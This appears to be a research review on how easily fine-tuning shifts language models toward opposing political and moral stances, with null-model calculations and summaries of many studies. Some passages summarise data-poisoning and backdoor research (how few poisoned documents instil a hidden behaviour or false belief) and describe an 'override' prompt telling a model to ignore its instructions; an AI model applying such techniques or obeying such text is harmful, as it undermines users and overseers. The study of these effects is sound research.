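Dividing by a total doesn't remove the influence of the starting point either. *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models* (2024) distinguishes a model's off-centre baseline from any resistance to moving in a particular direction. Its indices measure how much closer steering brings the model to an extreme, as a fraction of the distance between the two extremes. But a model that starts nine-tenths of the way to one extreme can score at most 0.1 in that direction and 0.9 in the other. To tell whether the gap between the two scores is larger than it should be, we need to predict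 the gap that the starting point alone would produce.

### What equally learnable sides would look like

The simplest prediction assumes that the model can learn both sides equally well. Call the starting stance score b, with positive values favouring side A, and suppose that each example moves the score by a fixed amount s toward its own side. After n examples, the score is b + sn in one arm and b − sn in the other. Setting these equal to +2 and −2, which correspond to 88% for each side's answer, gives

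examples to reach +2 = (2 − b) ÷ s

examples to reach −2 = (2 + b) ÷ s

If the model starts at b = 1.5 and each example moves it by s = 0.01, arm A needs 50 examples to move 0.5 and arm B needs 350 to move 3.5. Arm B needs seven times as many examples because it has seven times as far to move, so the difference doesn't show that its view is harder to instil.

The ratio also depends on the threshold the researchers choose. At ±4, the same model would need 250 and 550 examples, a ratio of only 2.2. The difference is always 2b ÷ s, so it stays at 300 and is the more stable number to report. Researchers could also measure resistance over equal distances from the start, in which case both arms need 100 examples per unit.

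This null model lets us calculate the residual asymmetry. Suppose arm A actually needed 50 examples and arm B needed 500. The starting point accounts for 350 of arm B's 500 examples, and the other 150 are unexplained. Equivalently, each example moved arm A by 0.010 and arm B by 0.007.

Everything here rests on s being constant, and under supervised fine-tuning it usually won't be. The toy calculation in the first section used a more realistic rule, under which the push fades as the target answer becomes likely. If k is the largest possible push, the numbers of examples become

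arm A: [(2 − b) + e² − e^b] ÷ k

arm B: [(2 + b) + e² − e^(−b)] ÷ k

The extra terms reflect the slow final approach to the threshold in both arms. Arm B starts far from the threshold but covers the early part of the distance quickly, so the ratio shrinks.

| Starting score b | Examples for A, constant push of 0.01 | Examples for B, constant push of 0.01 | Ratio B to A, constant push | Ratio B to A, fading push |
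|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 200 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 150 | 250 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| 1.0 | 100 | 300 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| 1.5 | 50 | 350 | 7.0 | 3.1 |

An observed ratio of 5 from a starting score of 1.5 would therefore mean that side B was easier to learn than expected if the push is constant, but harder than expected if the push fades. Equal distances don't solve the problem either, because a fading push makes it easier to move the first unit away from the prior than the first unit toward it.

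The balanced arm can help show which version is right. If the pushes are constant and equal, opposing examples cancel and the model stays at b. If the pushes weaken as an answer becomes more probable, the less probable answer gets the stronger push and the model moves toward zero. Drift toward neutral in the balanced arm is therefore not evidence that the disfavoured side is easier to learn.

The value of s can also change because additional passages have less effect when they repeat the same few arguments, and a small LoRA add-on may reach its limit in the arm that requires the larger shift. Errors in measuring b also affect the prediction. If the true starting score is 1.0 but a poor prompt or a biased judge makes it look like 1.5, the expected ratio under a constant push rises from 3 to 7. Researchers should therefore measure the full curve in each arm instead of a single crossing point.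 Questions on which the model starts near zero are especially useful because both versions then predict equal arms.

### Three asymmetries found by prompting

Three studies from 2026 reported that chat models shift further in one political direction than in the other. All three changed only the prompt, not the models' parameters, and in each study the models' starting point may explain some of the difference.

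*Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) found the largest difference. Six models answered 500 survey questions that divide American parties, and without any cue about who was asking, their answers were closer to Democrats' on 70–77% of them. That figure rose to 85–93% when the person asking claimed to be a progressive Democrat and fell to 14–43% when the person claimed to be a conservative Republican. By the paper's measure of distance between sets of answers, the models moved eight times as far right for the conservative as they moved left for the progressive.

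Much of this is consistent with the scale artefact. At the midpoints of those ranges, the rightward shift is 2.9 times the leftward shift in percentage points but only 1.8 times in log-odds. The conversion is rough because the percentages are shares of questions, not probabilities of an answer, but it suggests that a ceiling explains only part of the gap.

Törnberg and Schimmel also found that models that started further left moved further right under the conservative cue (a correlation of 0.80) and less far left under the progressive one (−0.79), as expected if there were a ceiling. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because each shift is measured from the same baseline it is correlated with. A model whose baseline came out too far left by chance would automatically appear to move further right and less far left. Also, with six models, a correlation of 0.80 falls just short of conventional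 significance.

Bućan, Sočec and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes*, gave seven models political personas and recorded how far their answers moved on scales from 0 to 100. The most extreme right-wing economic persona moved them 51.97 points on average, against 37.76 for its left-wing counterpart. The authoritarian persona moved them 49.30 points and the libertarian one 25.50. Bućan and colleagues attribute these gaps to the models' starting positions, because nearly all started on the left and all on the progressive side, so they had further to move in the other direction. The economic results support this explanation, since the models ended closer to the left-wing extreme (7.85 points away) than to the right-wing one (11.48), even though they moved less toward it.

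On authority, the models moved further under the authoritarian persona than under the libertarian one, and finished closer to its target. On the scale that measures attitudes to government most directly, where 100 is the libertarian end, they started at about 56. They fell to about 6 under the authoritarian persona, which is 89% of the available distance, and rose to about 85 under the libertarian one, which is 67%. The starting point is a less convincing explanation for this difference because it was so near the middle of the scale.

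Macmillan-Scott and colleagues found a gap in the other direction. Wording that favoured the side they labelled "pro" shifted answers by +0.74 on a five-point scale, while wording that favoured the opposite side shifted them by only −0.23. They suggest that the models' baseline stance may be involved but say that their design can't determine whether it is. Liberal user profiles also moved the models toward the "pro" side, so if the models leaned liberal to begin with, a ceiling effect would have produced the opposite pattern.

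The baseline is another possible cause. It came from national election surveys, whereas the two framed versions were separately written questions. Suppose the new questions drew answers about 0.26 points more "pro" than the survey questions, regardless of framing. Equal shifts of 0.49 in each direction would then appear as +0.74 and −0.23. A neutral version of the new questions would have shown whether this happened, much as a neutral arm does in fine-tuning.

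A model's initial preference can't explain every asymmetry of this kind. Blandfort and colleagues looked at cases where the model had no detectable initial preference. On a task about which group of people to save, 44% of these cases still shifted significantly further one way than the other (43% after correction for the large number of comparisons). The rate was 39% on a test of social stereotypes (29% after correction), but only 9% on a set of everyday dilemmas (3% after correction).

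Some of these asymmetries arose because prompts backfired. In a small pilot on emergency triage, GPT-5.2 chose patients arriving by private ambulance over patients arriving on foot 53% of the time. A note that the chief of emergency medicine preferred the ambulance patients cut this to 12%, and a note in favor of the patients on foot cut it to 19%. In their written reasoning in the main experiments, the models often treated such prompts as pressure to discriminate and argued against them.

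Supervised fine-tuning leaves little room for that reaction, since it raises the probability of the target text regardless of how the model would have replied. Bućan and colleagues also treat training as separate from prompting and more permanent, and suggest it may remove limits that prompting can't. A persona prompt also states the desired view outright, while a model trained on passages has to learn it from examples. An asymmetry under prompting is therefore weak evidence about how much data each arm would need, although prompting and fine-tuning share the problem of measuring from an off-centre start.

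## Can fine-tuning move a model equally far toward either side?

Supervised fine-tuning can move a base model almost all the way to either side of a political question, and on questions the training data cover, the shifts in the two directions are nearly equal. The two directions differ more under other training methods and when researchers try to move the trained models back.

### Eleven mixtures of opinion

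The best evidence comes from Liu and colleagues, who compared three pairs of groups: Democrats and Republicans, college graduates and people with at most a high-school education, and evangelical Protestants and everyone else. They kept only questions on which the two groups' most common answers fell on opposite sides of the scale's midpoint. This left 200 questions for party, 156 for education and 104 for religion. The training data included reworded versions of half the questions in each set. The questions in that half are called "covered" and the rest "uncovered".

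For each pair of groups, the researchers built eleven training sets in which the first group's share of the answers rose from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points. A set with 30% Democratic answers mirrors one with 70%, so the eleven sets form five mirrored pairs and one balanced set.

Each of three base models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B-Base and OLMo-2-7B, was trained in five ways. One used SFT alone. The other four began with SFT on a balanced mixture and continued with DPO, GRPO, or both in either order. In each case, only the last stage used the mixture under test.

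The main measure is an agreement score:

agreement = n₁ ÷ (n₁ + n₂)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of questions on which the model's most probable answer matches the majority answer of the first and second group. A score of 0.5 means that the model sides with both equally often. A second score compares agreement with p, the first group's share of the training answers:

amplification = agreement − p, if p is above 0.5

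amplification = p − agreement, if p is below 0.5

If 60% of the training answers are Democratic and the model gives the Democratic answer to 72% of the questions, amplification is 0.12, or 12 percentage points.

On covered questions, average amplification was positive in 44 of the 45 combinations of model, pair of groups and training path. It ranged from 13 to 17 points under SFT alone and from 0 to 8 points under SFT followed by DPO and then GRPO.

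Part of this amplification comes from counting only the most probable answer. Each covered question appears in the training data in 25 versions. If each version had a 60% chance of receiving a Democratic answer, about 85% of the questions would have a Democratic majority across their 25 versions, and a model that learned the majority answer to each question would score 0.85. When Liu and colleagues used the full answer probabilities instead, amplification shrank, most under SFT, but didn't disappear.

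On questions the training data did not cover, agreement still rose with the mixture percentage, mainly between 30% and 70%, and then levelled off. Average amplification was negative in all but two combinations, so the models usually leaned less strongly than their training data.

### Do opposite mixtures give opposite results?

The agreement scores can show an asymmetry between the two sides, which the amplification score can't because it averages over both. After SFT on party questions, Llama's agreement score was 0.00 when all the training answers were Republican, 0.51 when they were balanced and 0.98 when they were all Democratic. Across all eleven mixtures, its scores ranged from 0.00 to 0.99.

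Milder mixtures test this better, because extreme ones leave almost no room for the two sides to differ. SFT took Llama to 0.72 with 60% Democratic answers and to 0.26 with 40%, which put it 22 and 24 points from balance (0.5). Among the mirrored pairs that Liu and colleagues list for party, the largest gap came from SFT followed by GRPO, where the distances from balance were 20 points toward Democrats and 26 toward Republicans. A different random seed could plausibly produce a gap of that size.

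The average score over all eleven mixtures provides a broader check. It would be exactly 50% if every mixture and its mirror image gave mirrored results. The table also shows the averages over the five training paths.

| Agreement with | Questions | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B-Base | OLMo-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | covered | 50.3% | 51.8% | 49.8% |
| Democrats | uncovered | 50.5% | 55.0% | 49.8% |
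| College graduates | covered | 51.1% | 48.3% | 49.1% |
| College graduates | uncovered | 48.9% | 56.5% | 52.9% |
| Evangelicals | covered | 49.0% | 49.8% | 49.0% |
| Evangelicals | uncovered | 52.6% | 42.9% | 49.3% |

On covered questions, every average is within two points of 50%. There is no sign of an overall pull toward one group, though asymmetries at different mixtures could cancel out. On uncovered questions, Qwen leans toward Democrats and college graduates and away from evangelicals. This leaning might be inherited from web text, since such a leaning would show most clearly where the training examples gave no answer.

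But the base models' tendency to choose the first option could also explain some of it. On 67% of the covered religion questions, the evangelicals' majority answer came later in the list than everyone else's. If the uncovered questions are similar, any of this tendency that remains after fine-tuning would make a model look less evangelical.

Option order also causes a more serious problem. When Liu and colleagues reversed the order of the answers at test time, changing the mixture moved agreement in the opposite direction in most cases. A model that had learned opinions would have chosen the same answers in their new positions. These models had partly learned which number to give, and "2" should be no harder to learn than "4". The near-symmetry on covered questions may therefore be weak evidence of how easily a model learns the views themselves.

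Reasoning could break the symmetry if it favours one side. Liu and colleagues also trained models to reason in writing before answering, using arguments written by GPT-5.4 for whichever answer the mixture required. Agreement then followed the mixture roughly one for one, so amplification mostly vanished. But after SFT on balanced data, the three models gave the Democratic answer on 51% to 64% of party questions with reasoning, against 41% to 54% without it. This is weak evidence of a pull toward one side, since each score comes from at most 100 questions. GPT-5.4's arguments may also have been more persuasive for the Democratic answers, although Liu and colleagues checked that those for the two sides were similar in length and hedging.

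### What it takes to undo a preference

Liu and colleagues then further trained models that already had a preference, starting with eleven copies of Llama, each trained with SFT on a different mixture of party answers. For every copy, a second round of SFT on some mixture of between 40% and 60% Democratic answers produced equal alignment with both parties. The same was true of Qwen and OLMo.

DPO shifted the most extreme copies only when a clear majority of the examples favoured the opposing side, and the majority required was similar for both sides. The copy trained only on Republican answers stayed Republican when up to 60% of the DPO data favoured Democrats, became neutral (a score between 0.4 and 0.6) at 70% and turned Democratic at 80%. The copy trained only on Democratic answers stayed Democratic when up to 60% of the data favoured Republicans and turned Republican at 70%. The mixtures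 changed in steps of 10 points, so the difference between 70% and 80% is too small to interpret.

Under GRPO, the all-Democratic copy became neutral when at least 80% of the rewards went to Republican answers, but the all-Republican copy stayed Republican even when every reward went to Democratic answers. The likely reason is that the all-Republican copy (agreement score 0.00) wrote almost no Democratic answers for GRPO to reward, while the all-Democratic copy (0.98) still wrote a few Republican ones. A small difference in how completely SFT had worked could therefore have led to a large difference after GRPO, even if Republican opinions are no harder to remove.

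Combining DPO and GRPO generally made a preference harder to remove, though the effect of their order varied by model. With DPO first and GRPO last, 4 of Llama's 11 copies, 5 of Qwen's and 8 of OLMo's did not reach equal alignment at any final mixture. With the order reversed, the numbers were 3 for Llama, 7 for Qwen and 0 for OLMo.

Other research also suggests that SFT has the most influence on a model's stance. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 base models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on general instruction data not designed to take sides. At intervals during training, they asked the models 550 questions on 11 topics, and GPT-4o classified each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed. Training on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, raised the neutral share of the 3-billion-parameter Llama's answers on immigration by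 38 points. The share neared its peak in the first 9% of training. Training on Alpaca, a synthetic dataset of everyday tasks, raised the supportive share by 15 points.

DPO on a standard preference dataset then changed the share of each stance by at most 13 points on abortion, immigration and climate change. Bhatia and colleagues explain that the preferred and rejected answers in such datasets usually express nearly the same values, so the model has little to learn from the contrast. When they built a dataset in which the paired answers did differ in values, preference training reshaped the models' stances. Even on the standard dataset, though, SimPO, a variant of DPO that keeps no frozen reference copy of the model, raised the supportive share on climate change by 27 points.

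DPO's frozen reference copy and much lower learning rate are likely reasons it preserved so much in Liu and colleagues' runs. Weak contrast can't explain the result, because their pairs set the two groups' answers directly against each other.

### Which side's answers hold better

Two copies with equal and opposite scores may still differ in how easily they change their answers. Liu and colleagues tested this with five interventions on Llama:

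- an endorsement, which mentions the other side's answer in the prompt, sometimes as the choice of most people or of researchers;
- an override, which tells the model to ignore its instructions and give the other side's answer;
- steering, which adds a push toward the other side to the model's internal activity;
- halving the parameter changes made in the last training stage;
- further training on 40 examples of the other side's answers.

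The flip rate measures how often a copy that gave its own side's answer to a question switched to the other side's. The table gives average flip rates on covered questions for copies trained in two stages, grouped by their leaning after each stage.

| Leaning after first and last stage | Copies | Endorsement | Override | Steering | Last stage halved | 40 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral, then Democratic | 15 | 9% | 39% | 30% | 13% | 29% |
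| Neutral, then Republican | 15 | 2% | 10% | 16% | 11% | 36% |
| Democratic throughout | 20 | 2% | 14% | 8% | 1% | 26% |
| Republican throughout | 23 | 0% | 2% | 6% | 0% | 20% |
| Republican, then Democratic | 8 | 1% | 2% | 5% | 59% | 37% |
| Democratic, then Republican | 9 | 2% | 6% | 23% | 48% | 35% |

The clearest result is that early training has a lasting effect. Copies whose first stage gave them a clear preference were harder to flip with a prompt than copies that began neutral. When the last stage had reversed the first, halving the changes from the last stage brought back about half of the old answers. Those answers came from fine-tuning, so their return is not evidence of elasticity, the claim that models easily return to what they learned in pretraining.

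The Democratic and Republican rows differ most under the override. Among the two-stage copies, which began neutral, it flipped 39% of answers in those that became Democratic and 10% in those that became Republican. Among the three-stage copies, it flipped 54% and 15%, respectively. If the models were reverting to a left-leaning pretraining prior, the Republican copies should have been easier to flip. With 40 opposing examples they were, but only by 7 percentage points in the two-stage copies and 3 in the three-stage copies.

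We don't know whether these gaps exceed the variation between seeds, because Liu and colleagues trained with three seeds but reported the spread only for agreement and amplification. For Llama's agreement scores, the typical spread was 2 to 6 points. The 29-point gap under the override is far larger than that, but the 7-point gaps under the endorsement and the 40 examples are just above that range. Flip rates may also vary more between seeds than agreement does, since two copies of the model can choose the same answers with very different confidence.

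The evidence is also weaker than the number of copies in each row suggests, because all the copies descend from three SFT runs (one Republican, one balanced and one Democratic). Anything peculiar to one of those runs would affect every copy made from it.

The gap between the two sides also depends on the training method. Among copies that began neutral and had a second round of SFT, the override flipped 19% of answers in the Democratic copies and 13% in the Republican ones. When the second round used DPO, the figures were 59% and 10%, and with GRPO they were 37% and 6%. The small gap after SFT suggests that Republican opinions are not inherently more stable.

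### Earlier left-right experiments

Chen, He and colleagues (2024) reported larger differences between the sides in *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?*, but many of these come from the training data. They had GPT-4 write about 1,000 questions on each of six topics, with a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer to each question. They then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5 on one side's answers about one topic at a time. GPT-4 rated the fine-tuned models' answers as left-leaning, neutral or right-leaning, and they calculated the score by subtracting the share of left-leaning answers from the share of right-leaning ones.

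One test comes close to measuring resistance. Before fine-tuning, Llama-2 was almost exactly neutral on immigration, with a score of −0.02. Fine-tuning on 100 left-leaning examples about gender and sexuality lowered its immigration score to about −0.7, while 100 right-leaning examples hardly changed it. With the full dataset, the score moved 0.80 to the left or 0.24 to the right, depending on which side's examples were used. The starting point can't explain this gap, because the model had almost equal room to move in either direction.

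The likely cause is that the left-leaning answers were more partisan than the right-leaning ones. When GPT-4 rated the answers it had written about gender, it rated 98% of the left-leaning ones as left, but only 43% of the right-leaning ones as right and 49% as neutral. On the scale used for the models, the left-leaning set scores −0.98 and the right-leaning set +0.35. The left-leaning answers were therefore 2.8 times as partisan, and they moved the model 3.3 times as far.

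The models trained on right-leaning data also closely reproduced this mixture of right and neutral answers. The table compares the right-leaning training answers on each topic with Llama-2's answers on that topic after training.

| Topic | Training answers rated right | Trained model's answers rated right |
|---|---|---|
| Crime and guns | 88.0% | 88.3% |
| Economy and inequality | 89.0% | 90.3% |
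| Gender and sexuality | 42.7% | 43.3% |
| Immigration | 87.7% | 89.2% |
| Race | 53.0% | 54.5% |
| Science | 35.0% | 36.1% |

The match is within two points on every topic, even though the model started far to the left on race and gender and near neutral on science. This is the most direct evidence here that a model's stance follows its training data. However, the test reused training questions, so the model may have remembered many of the answers.

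Chen and colleagues also gave the trained models the Political Compass Test, whose statements were not in the training data. Averaged over the six training topics, Llama-2 moved 0.64 to the left after left-leaning training and 0.15 to the right after right-leaning training. GPT-3.5 moved 0.56 to the left and 0.81 to the right. Both models learned from answers to the same questions, so better arguments on one side can't explain why Llama-2 moved further left and GPT-3.5 moved further right. Their starting points may have contributed, since GPT-3.5 began further left on five of the six training topics and had more room to move right.

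Agiza, Mostagir and Reda (*PoliTune*, 2024) also moved Llama3-8B in both directions. Their right-leaning data came from posts on Truth Social, which has a conservative audience, and their left-leaning data from Democratic forums on Reddit. The study can't show whether one direction was easier, because the data differed in source, style and size (9,000 examples against 11,000) and the results appear only as plots. Agiza and colleagues also found that unstructured text without instructions was an inefficient way to shift the model. A farming experiment that trains on plain passages may therefore need more text in both arms.

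### From survey answers to moral views

These studies support the view that a model's stance follows its training data, most strongly for SFT on questions that the data cover. Chen and colleagues found that 1,000 partisan examples shifted Llama-2 even when mixed with 52,000 general ones. Liu and colleagues used no opinion examples at all. They trained smaller models on other models' answers to mathematics, general-knowledge and language questions, and the smaller models still picked up a slight preference for the group their teacher favoured. This could affect the neutral arm of a farming experiment, because passages that give no verdict may still carry a leaning from the model that wrote them.

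The starting model still matters under training gentler than SFT. When Liu and colleagues began from chat models instead of base models, the agreement scores differed by only 2 points on average after SFT, but by more after DPO and GRPO, especially when most of the examples were Republican. They suggest that the chat models' initial preferences may be responsible.

Tests on survey opinions could miss an asymmetry that might appear with a moral view. In the direct-answer runs, each example paired a question with an answer and gave no reasons, so the training data didn't include stronger arguments for one side than the other. Democrats and Republicans also appear often in web text. A model that recognises the pattern in its examples can answer a new question as a typical member of that party would, without learning anything new about the issue. A base model may represent people who think raising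 animals for food is wrong in much less detail, or may have learned about them mostly from text written by their opponents.

The amount of training is a further limitation. Liu and colleagues made three passes over 2,500 party examples, enough for SFT to reach almost complete agreement with either party. If one side had needed 200 examples and the other 1,000, both models would still have finished at the same extremes. Measuring resistance to a moral view requires scores from much earlier in training, before either model reaches its ceiling.

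## Do larger models need more data to shift?

There is no good evidence that larger models generally need more data to change their stance. The closest study, on animal welfare, found several weaker effects in the larger of two models, but the models also differed in family and numerical precision. In most other research, larger models learn at least as much from each fine-tuning example. A larger model could still need more data to move toward one side if pretraining left it leaning further toward the other.

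### The same passages in two models

Brazilek and Dunn wrote 1,000 pairs of passages on 100 topics, 100 pairs for each of ten features of writing. In one pair on moral vocabulary, the first passage is about a moral duty to free animals trapped in ventilation shafts, and the second is about a protocol for removing them so that they don't block or contaminate the shaft. For each feature, they trained one copy of a model on the 100 passages with the feature and another on the 100 without it. They did this for two base models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, with five random seeds each, which made 200 fine-tuned copies.

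For each feature, the table shows how much higher the copy trained with it scored than the copy trained without it. All nine effects were statistically significant on Llama. The tenth feature, first-person narration, had no significant effect on either model.

| Feature | Effect on Llama (1B) | Effect on Mistral (7B) | Significant on Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty | +0.192 | +0.013 | no |
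| Moral vocabulary | +0.174 | +0.073 | yes |
| Emotion words | +0.171 | +0.043 | no |
| Evaluative claims | +0.164 | +0.039 | no |
| Narrative structure | +0.162 | +0.029 | yes |
| Severity of harm | +0.103 | +0.110 | yes |
| Immediate time frame | +0.069 | +0.069 | yes |
| Concrete description | −0.064 | −0.072 | yes |
| Hedging | −0.142 | −0.095 | yes |

The five effects at the top of the table were on average 77% smaller on Mistral. The other four were only 8% smaller in total, and hedging was the only one of them that shrank. Brazilek and Dunn suggest that the 7-billion-parameter model has stronger priors and that 100 passages are barely enough to shift it. They expect the missing effects to become significant with more passages. They may be right, but noise alone doesn't explain the gap between Mistral and Llama. The p-value for certainty on Mistral (0.12) implies a 95% interval of roughly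 −0.01 to +0.03, far below the +0.192 on Llama.

### Does the larger model have a stronger prior?

The starting scores don't support this explanation. Before fine-tuning, Mistral scored +0.594 and Llama +0.774, so the larger model began with the weaker preference for animal welfare. The comparison is rough because the scores are averages per token and the two models divide text into tokens differently.

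Three of the nine effects were as large on Mistral as on Llama, or slightly larger. If Mistral's prior were strong in the sense of being hard to move, wherever it started, all nine should have been smaller. Some shrinkage among Llama's top five effects was likely on any second model, because an effect can rank highest partly through a chance match between Llama and those 100 passages.

How far each copy moved from its own starting point is more informative than the gap between copies. The next table shows this movement for four features, with some values calculated from the reported scores and gaps.

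| Training passages | Change in Llama | Change in Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| With moral vocabulary | +0.117 | +0.159 |
| Without moral vocabulary | −0.057 | +0.086 |
| With evaluative claims | +0.089 | +0.085 |
| Without evaluative claims | −0.075 | +0.046 |
| With severe harm | +0.055 | +0.052 |
| With mild harm | −0.048 | −0.058 |
| With certain claims | −0.086 | +0.016 |
| With tentative claims | −0.278 | +0.003 |

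The passages with moral vocabulary moved Mistral further than Llama. The gap between Mistral's two copies was small only because the procedural passages also raised its score, whereas they lowered Llama's. In the certainty comparison, both Llama copies lost some of their preference for animal welfare, while Mistral hardly moved. Much of the reason the effect appears weaker on the larger model is therefore that Llama's scores tend to drift downward on passages without the feature.

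Brazilek and Dunn take Mistral's smaller losses as a sign that its prior is harder to erode. This training recipe may instead disrupt a small model more, whatever the text is about. A neutral arm on an unrelated subject could distinguish the two explanations, but the study didn't include one. It also had no arm arguing against animal welfare, where a strong pro-welfare prior should matter most.

Some of the effects that shrank also have little to do with morality. In one certainty pair, both passages concern whether sensors have detected a trapped animal. Neither takes a moral position, so a weak response to the contrast between them doesn't show that a model would resist a moral argument.

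The models also come from different families. *Selecting Large Language Model to Fine-tune via Rectified Scaling Law* (Lin, Huang and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier evidence that the outcome of fine-tuning depends on a model's architecture, such as its number of layers and attention heads, as well as its size. A comparison with one model per family can't separate the effect of size from that of architecture.

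Brazilek and Dunn also used different numerical precision for the two models, training Llama with 32-bit numbers and Mistral with a 16-bit format so that it would fit in memory. The 16-bit format keeps only two or three significant digits, so if it also applied to the weights of the LoRA add-on, rounding could have erased small adjustments. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026), a study of whether researchers can tell which texts a model was trained on, similarly cautions that its runs with 13-billion-parameter models used 8-bit precision, which could have flattened a trend with size.

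### What larger models learn from each example

Early work on fine-tuning and size measured loss, which is lower when a model predicts the target text better. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *When Scaling Meets LLM Finetuning*, trained models of 1 to 16 billion parameters on translation and summarisation and fitted the results to

loss = A ÷ (N^α × D^β) + E

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of fine-tuning examples. The other letters are constants fitted to the data, including E, the loss that remains however large N and D become.

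By this formula, the data needed to reach a given loss falls in proportion to N^(−α/β). For LoRA, α was clearly larger than β, so doubling the size of the model more than halved the data it needed. But doubling the data divides the part of the loss above E by 2^β at every model size, so the larger model needs less data only because it starts with a lower loss. Translation also has no opposed sides, so the formula can't be used to predict how a larger model would respond to text that contradicts its prior.

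Lin and colleagues made this head start explicit. They fine-tuned 30 models, of 100 million to 7 billion parameters, on between 200 and 1.6 million examples, and found that loss often fell slowly at first. Their formula is

loss = B ÷ (D₀ + D^β) + E

where D₀, the "pre-learned data size", stands for what pretraining has already taught the model about the task. When D₀ is large, the first few hundred examples hardly lower the loss.

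This offers some support for Brazilek and Dunn's explanation, since a model with a strong prior in favour of animal welfare might shift little after 100 more passages on that side. By the same reasoning, though, passages against animal welfare should have a larger early effect, because pretraining has taught the model less of that view. The fading-push version of the null model also predicts this difference.

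Studies of unwanted training data come closer to measuring how much each example shifts a model. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023), researchers added 100 misleading examples to the training data of models with 770 million to 11 billion parameters to make them misclassify text. The 3-billion-parameter model misclassified text more than twice as often as the smallest model, and larger models reached the same error rate in fewer training steps than smaller ones.

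Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, tested this on 24 chat models from eight series, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each training set had 5,000 examples, at most 2% of them unwanted. One kind of unwanted example expressed hostility toward a politician, which was the closest of their tests to training a stance. The researchers measured how much each model's score changed from before to after training, and larger models generally changed more.

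In the Gemma 2 series, by contrast, larger models picked up less of the unwanted behaviour, and the trend was strongest for political hostility. Bowen and colleagues suggest that Google's training methods could explain this, or that the smallest model could be unusually easy to influence. A comparison of only two sizes from one family could have given the opposite of the full study's result.

The result has two other weaknesses as evidence about resistance. The data pushed the models in only one direction, so we can't tell whether larger models would also have learned to praise the politician faster. The models had also been safety-trained, and Bowen and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning may undo this training more easily in larger models. They propose comparing the trends for harmful and harmless behaviour, which would serve a similar purpose to fine-tuning in the opposite direction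 as well.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that model size made no difference to how many unwanted documents were needed to instil a hidden behaviour during pretraining. In models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, 250 documents were enough and 100 were not. The largest model saw more than 20 times as much other text as the smallest. If that text diluted the effect, the larger model must have learned more from each unwanted document; otherwise, the two learned about equally well. In either case, the result doesn't suggest that larger models need more examples.

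Factual beliefs show a similar pattern. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained models on 40,000 synthetic documents supporting a false claim, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. They report that the method works better on larger models. Prior knowledge offered some protection, since claims that contradicted basic science or history remained fragile when the researchers challenged them. They did not test moral beliefs, which they list as an open question.

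Direct evidence on moral judgments is scarce, and no known study fine-tunes models of several sizes toward opposed moral positions. *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) compared pretrained and fine-tuned versions of models with 1, 2 and 27 billion parameters, looking for the human tendency to judge harmful side effects as more intentional than helpful ones. The fine-tuned models showed this tendency at all three sizes, most strongly at 27 billion. But none of the models was trained toward an opposed view, so the study can't measure resistance. *Do VLMs Have a Moral Backbone?* (2026) tested models that process both images and text, and found that larger ones were not reliably better at keeping their moral answers when prompts challenged them. Some larger Qwen models changed their answers more easily than smaller ones.

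### Two sizes under the null model

A larger model can be easier to train toward both sides and still show a larger asymmetry. In the null model, reaching +2 takes (2 − b) ÷ s examples and reaching −2 takes (2 + b) ÷ s, where b is the starting score and s is the shift per example. Both results could occur together if the larger model learned twice as fast but started further toward side A, much as the larger Qwen3 base models leaned further toward refusing harmful requests.

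| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Starting score b | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Shift per example s | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Examples to reach side A | 150 | 25 |
| Examples to reach side B | 250 | 175 |
| Ratio of B to A | 1.7 | 7.0 |

The larger model needs 30% fewer examples than the smaller model to adopt side B, although the ratio alone makes it seem far more resistant to that side. Neither model has any tendency to favour side A beyond its starting score.

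If the larger model's advantage in learning speed is smaller, whether it needs more data than the smaller model depends on the side. When each example moves it by 0.012 instead of 0.02, it needs about 42 examples for side A and 292 for side B. This is less data than the smaller model needs in one arm and more in the other, so a study with only one arm could conclude either that larger models need more data or that they need less.

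The pattern also holds if the push fades as the target answer becomes likely. When this fading push is twice as strong in the larger model at every point, the ratio rises from 1.3 to 3.1, and the larger model still needs less data on both sides.

Under both rules, the learning speed cancels out of the ratio. With a constant push the ratio is (2 + b) ÷ (2 − b), so a model that starts at 1.5 should have a ratio of 7 whether it learns quickly or slowly. The models' starting points therefore fully explain a rise from 1.7 to 7.0 in this example. If both models had started at 0.5, the same rise would leave a large asymmetry unexplained.

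### When training settings look like an effect of size

The speed s depends as much on the training settings as on the model, so the same settings may not push models of two sizes equally hard. The learning rate is the clearest example. In *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning*, Chen, Villar and Hayou (2026) worked out how the best rate should change with a model's width, which is the number of values it uses to represent each token. In the usual form of LoRA, where matrix B starts at zero, the best rate is inversely proportional to the square root of the width. Mistral-7B is twice as wide as Llama-3.2-1B, so its best rate should be about 30% lower.

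Brazilek and Dunn used the same learning rate for both models. By this theory, Mistral should have received the stronger push, so the shared rate doesn't easily explain its weaker effects. Bowen and colleagues also used one rate for all their models. That could have exaggerated their finding, because each example would have pushed wider models harder.

The theory is only a rough guide across model families. *LoRA Without Regret*, a study by the AI company Thinking Machines, tested a range of learning rates on 14 Llama and Qwen models and found that the best rate changed with width differently in the two families.

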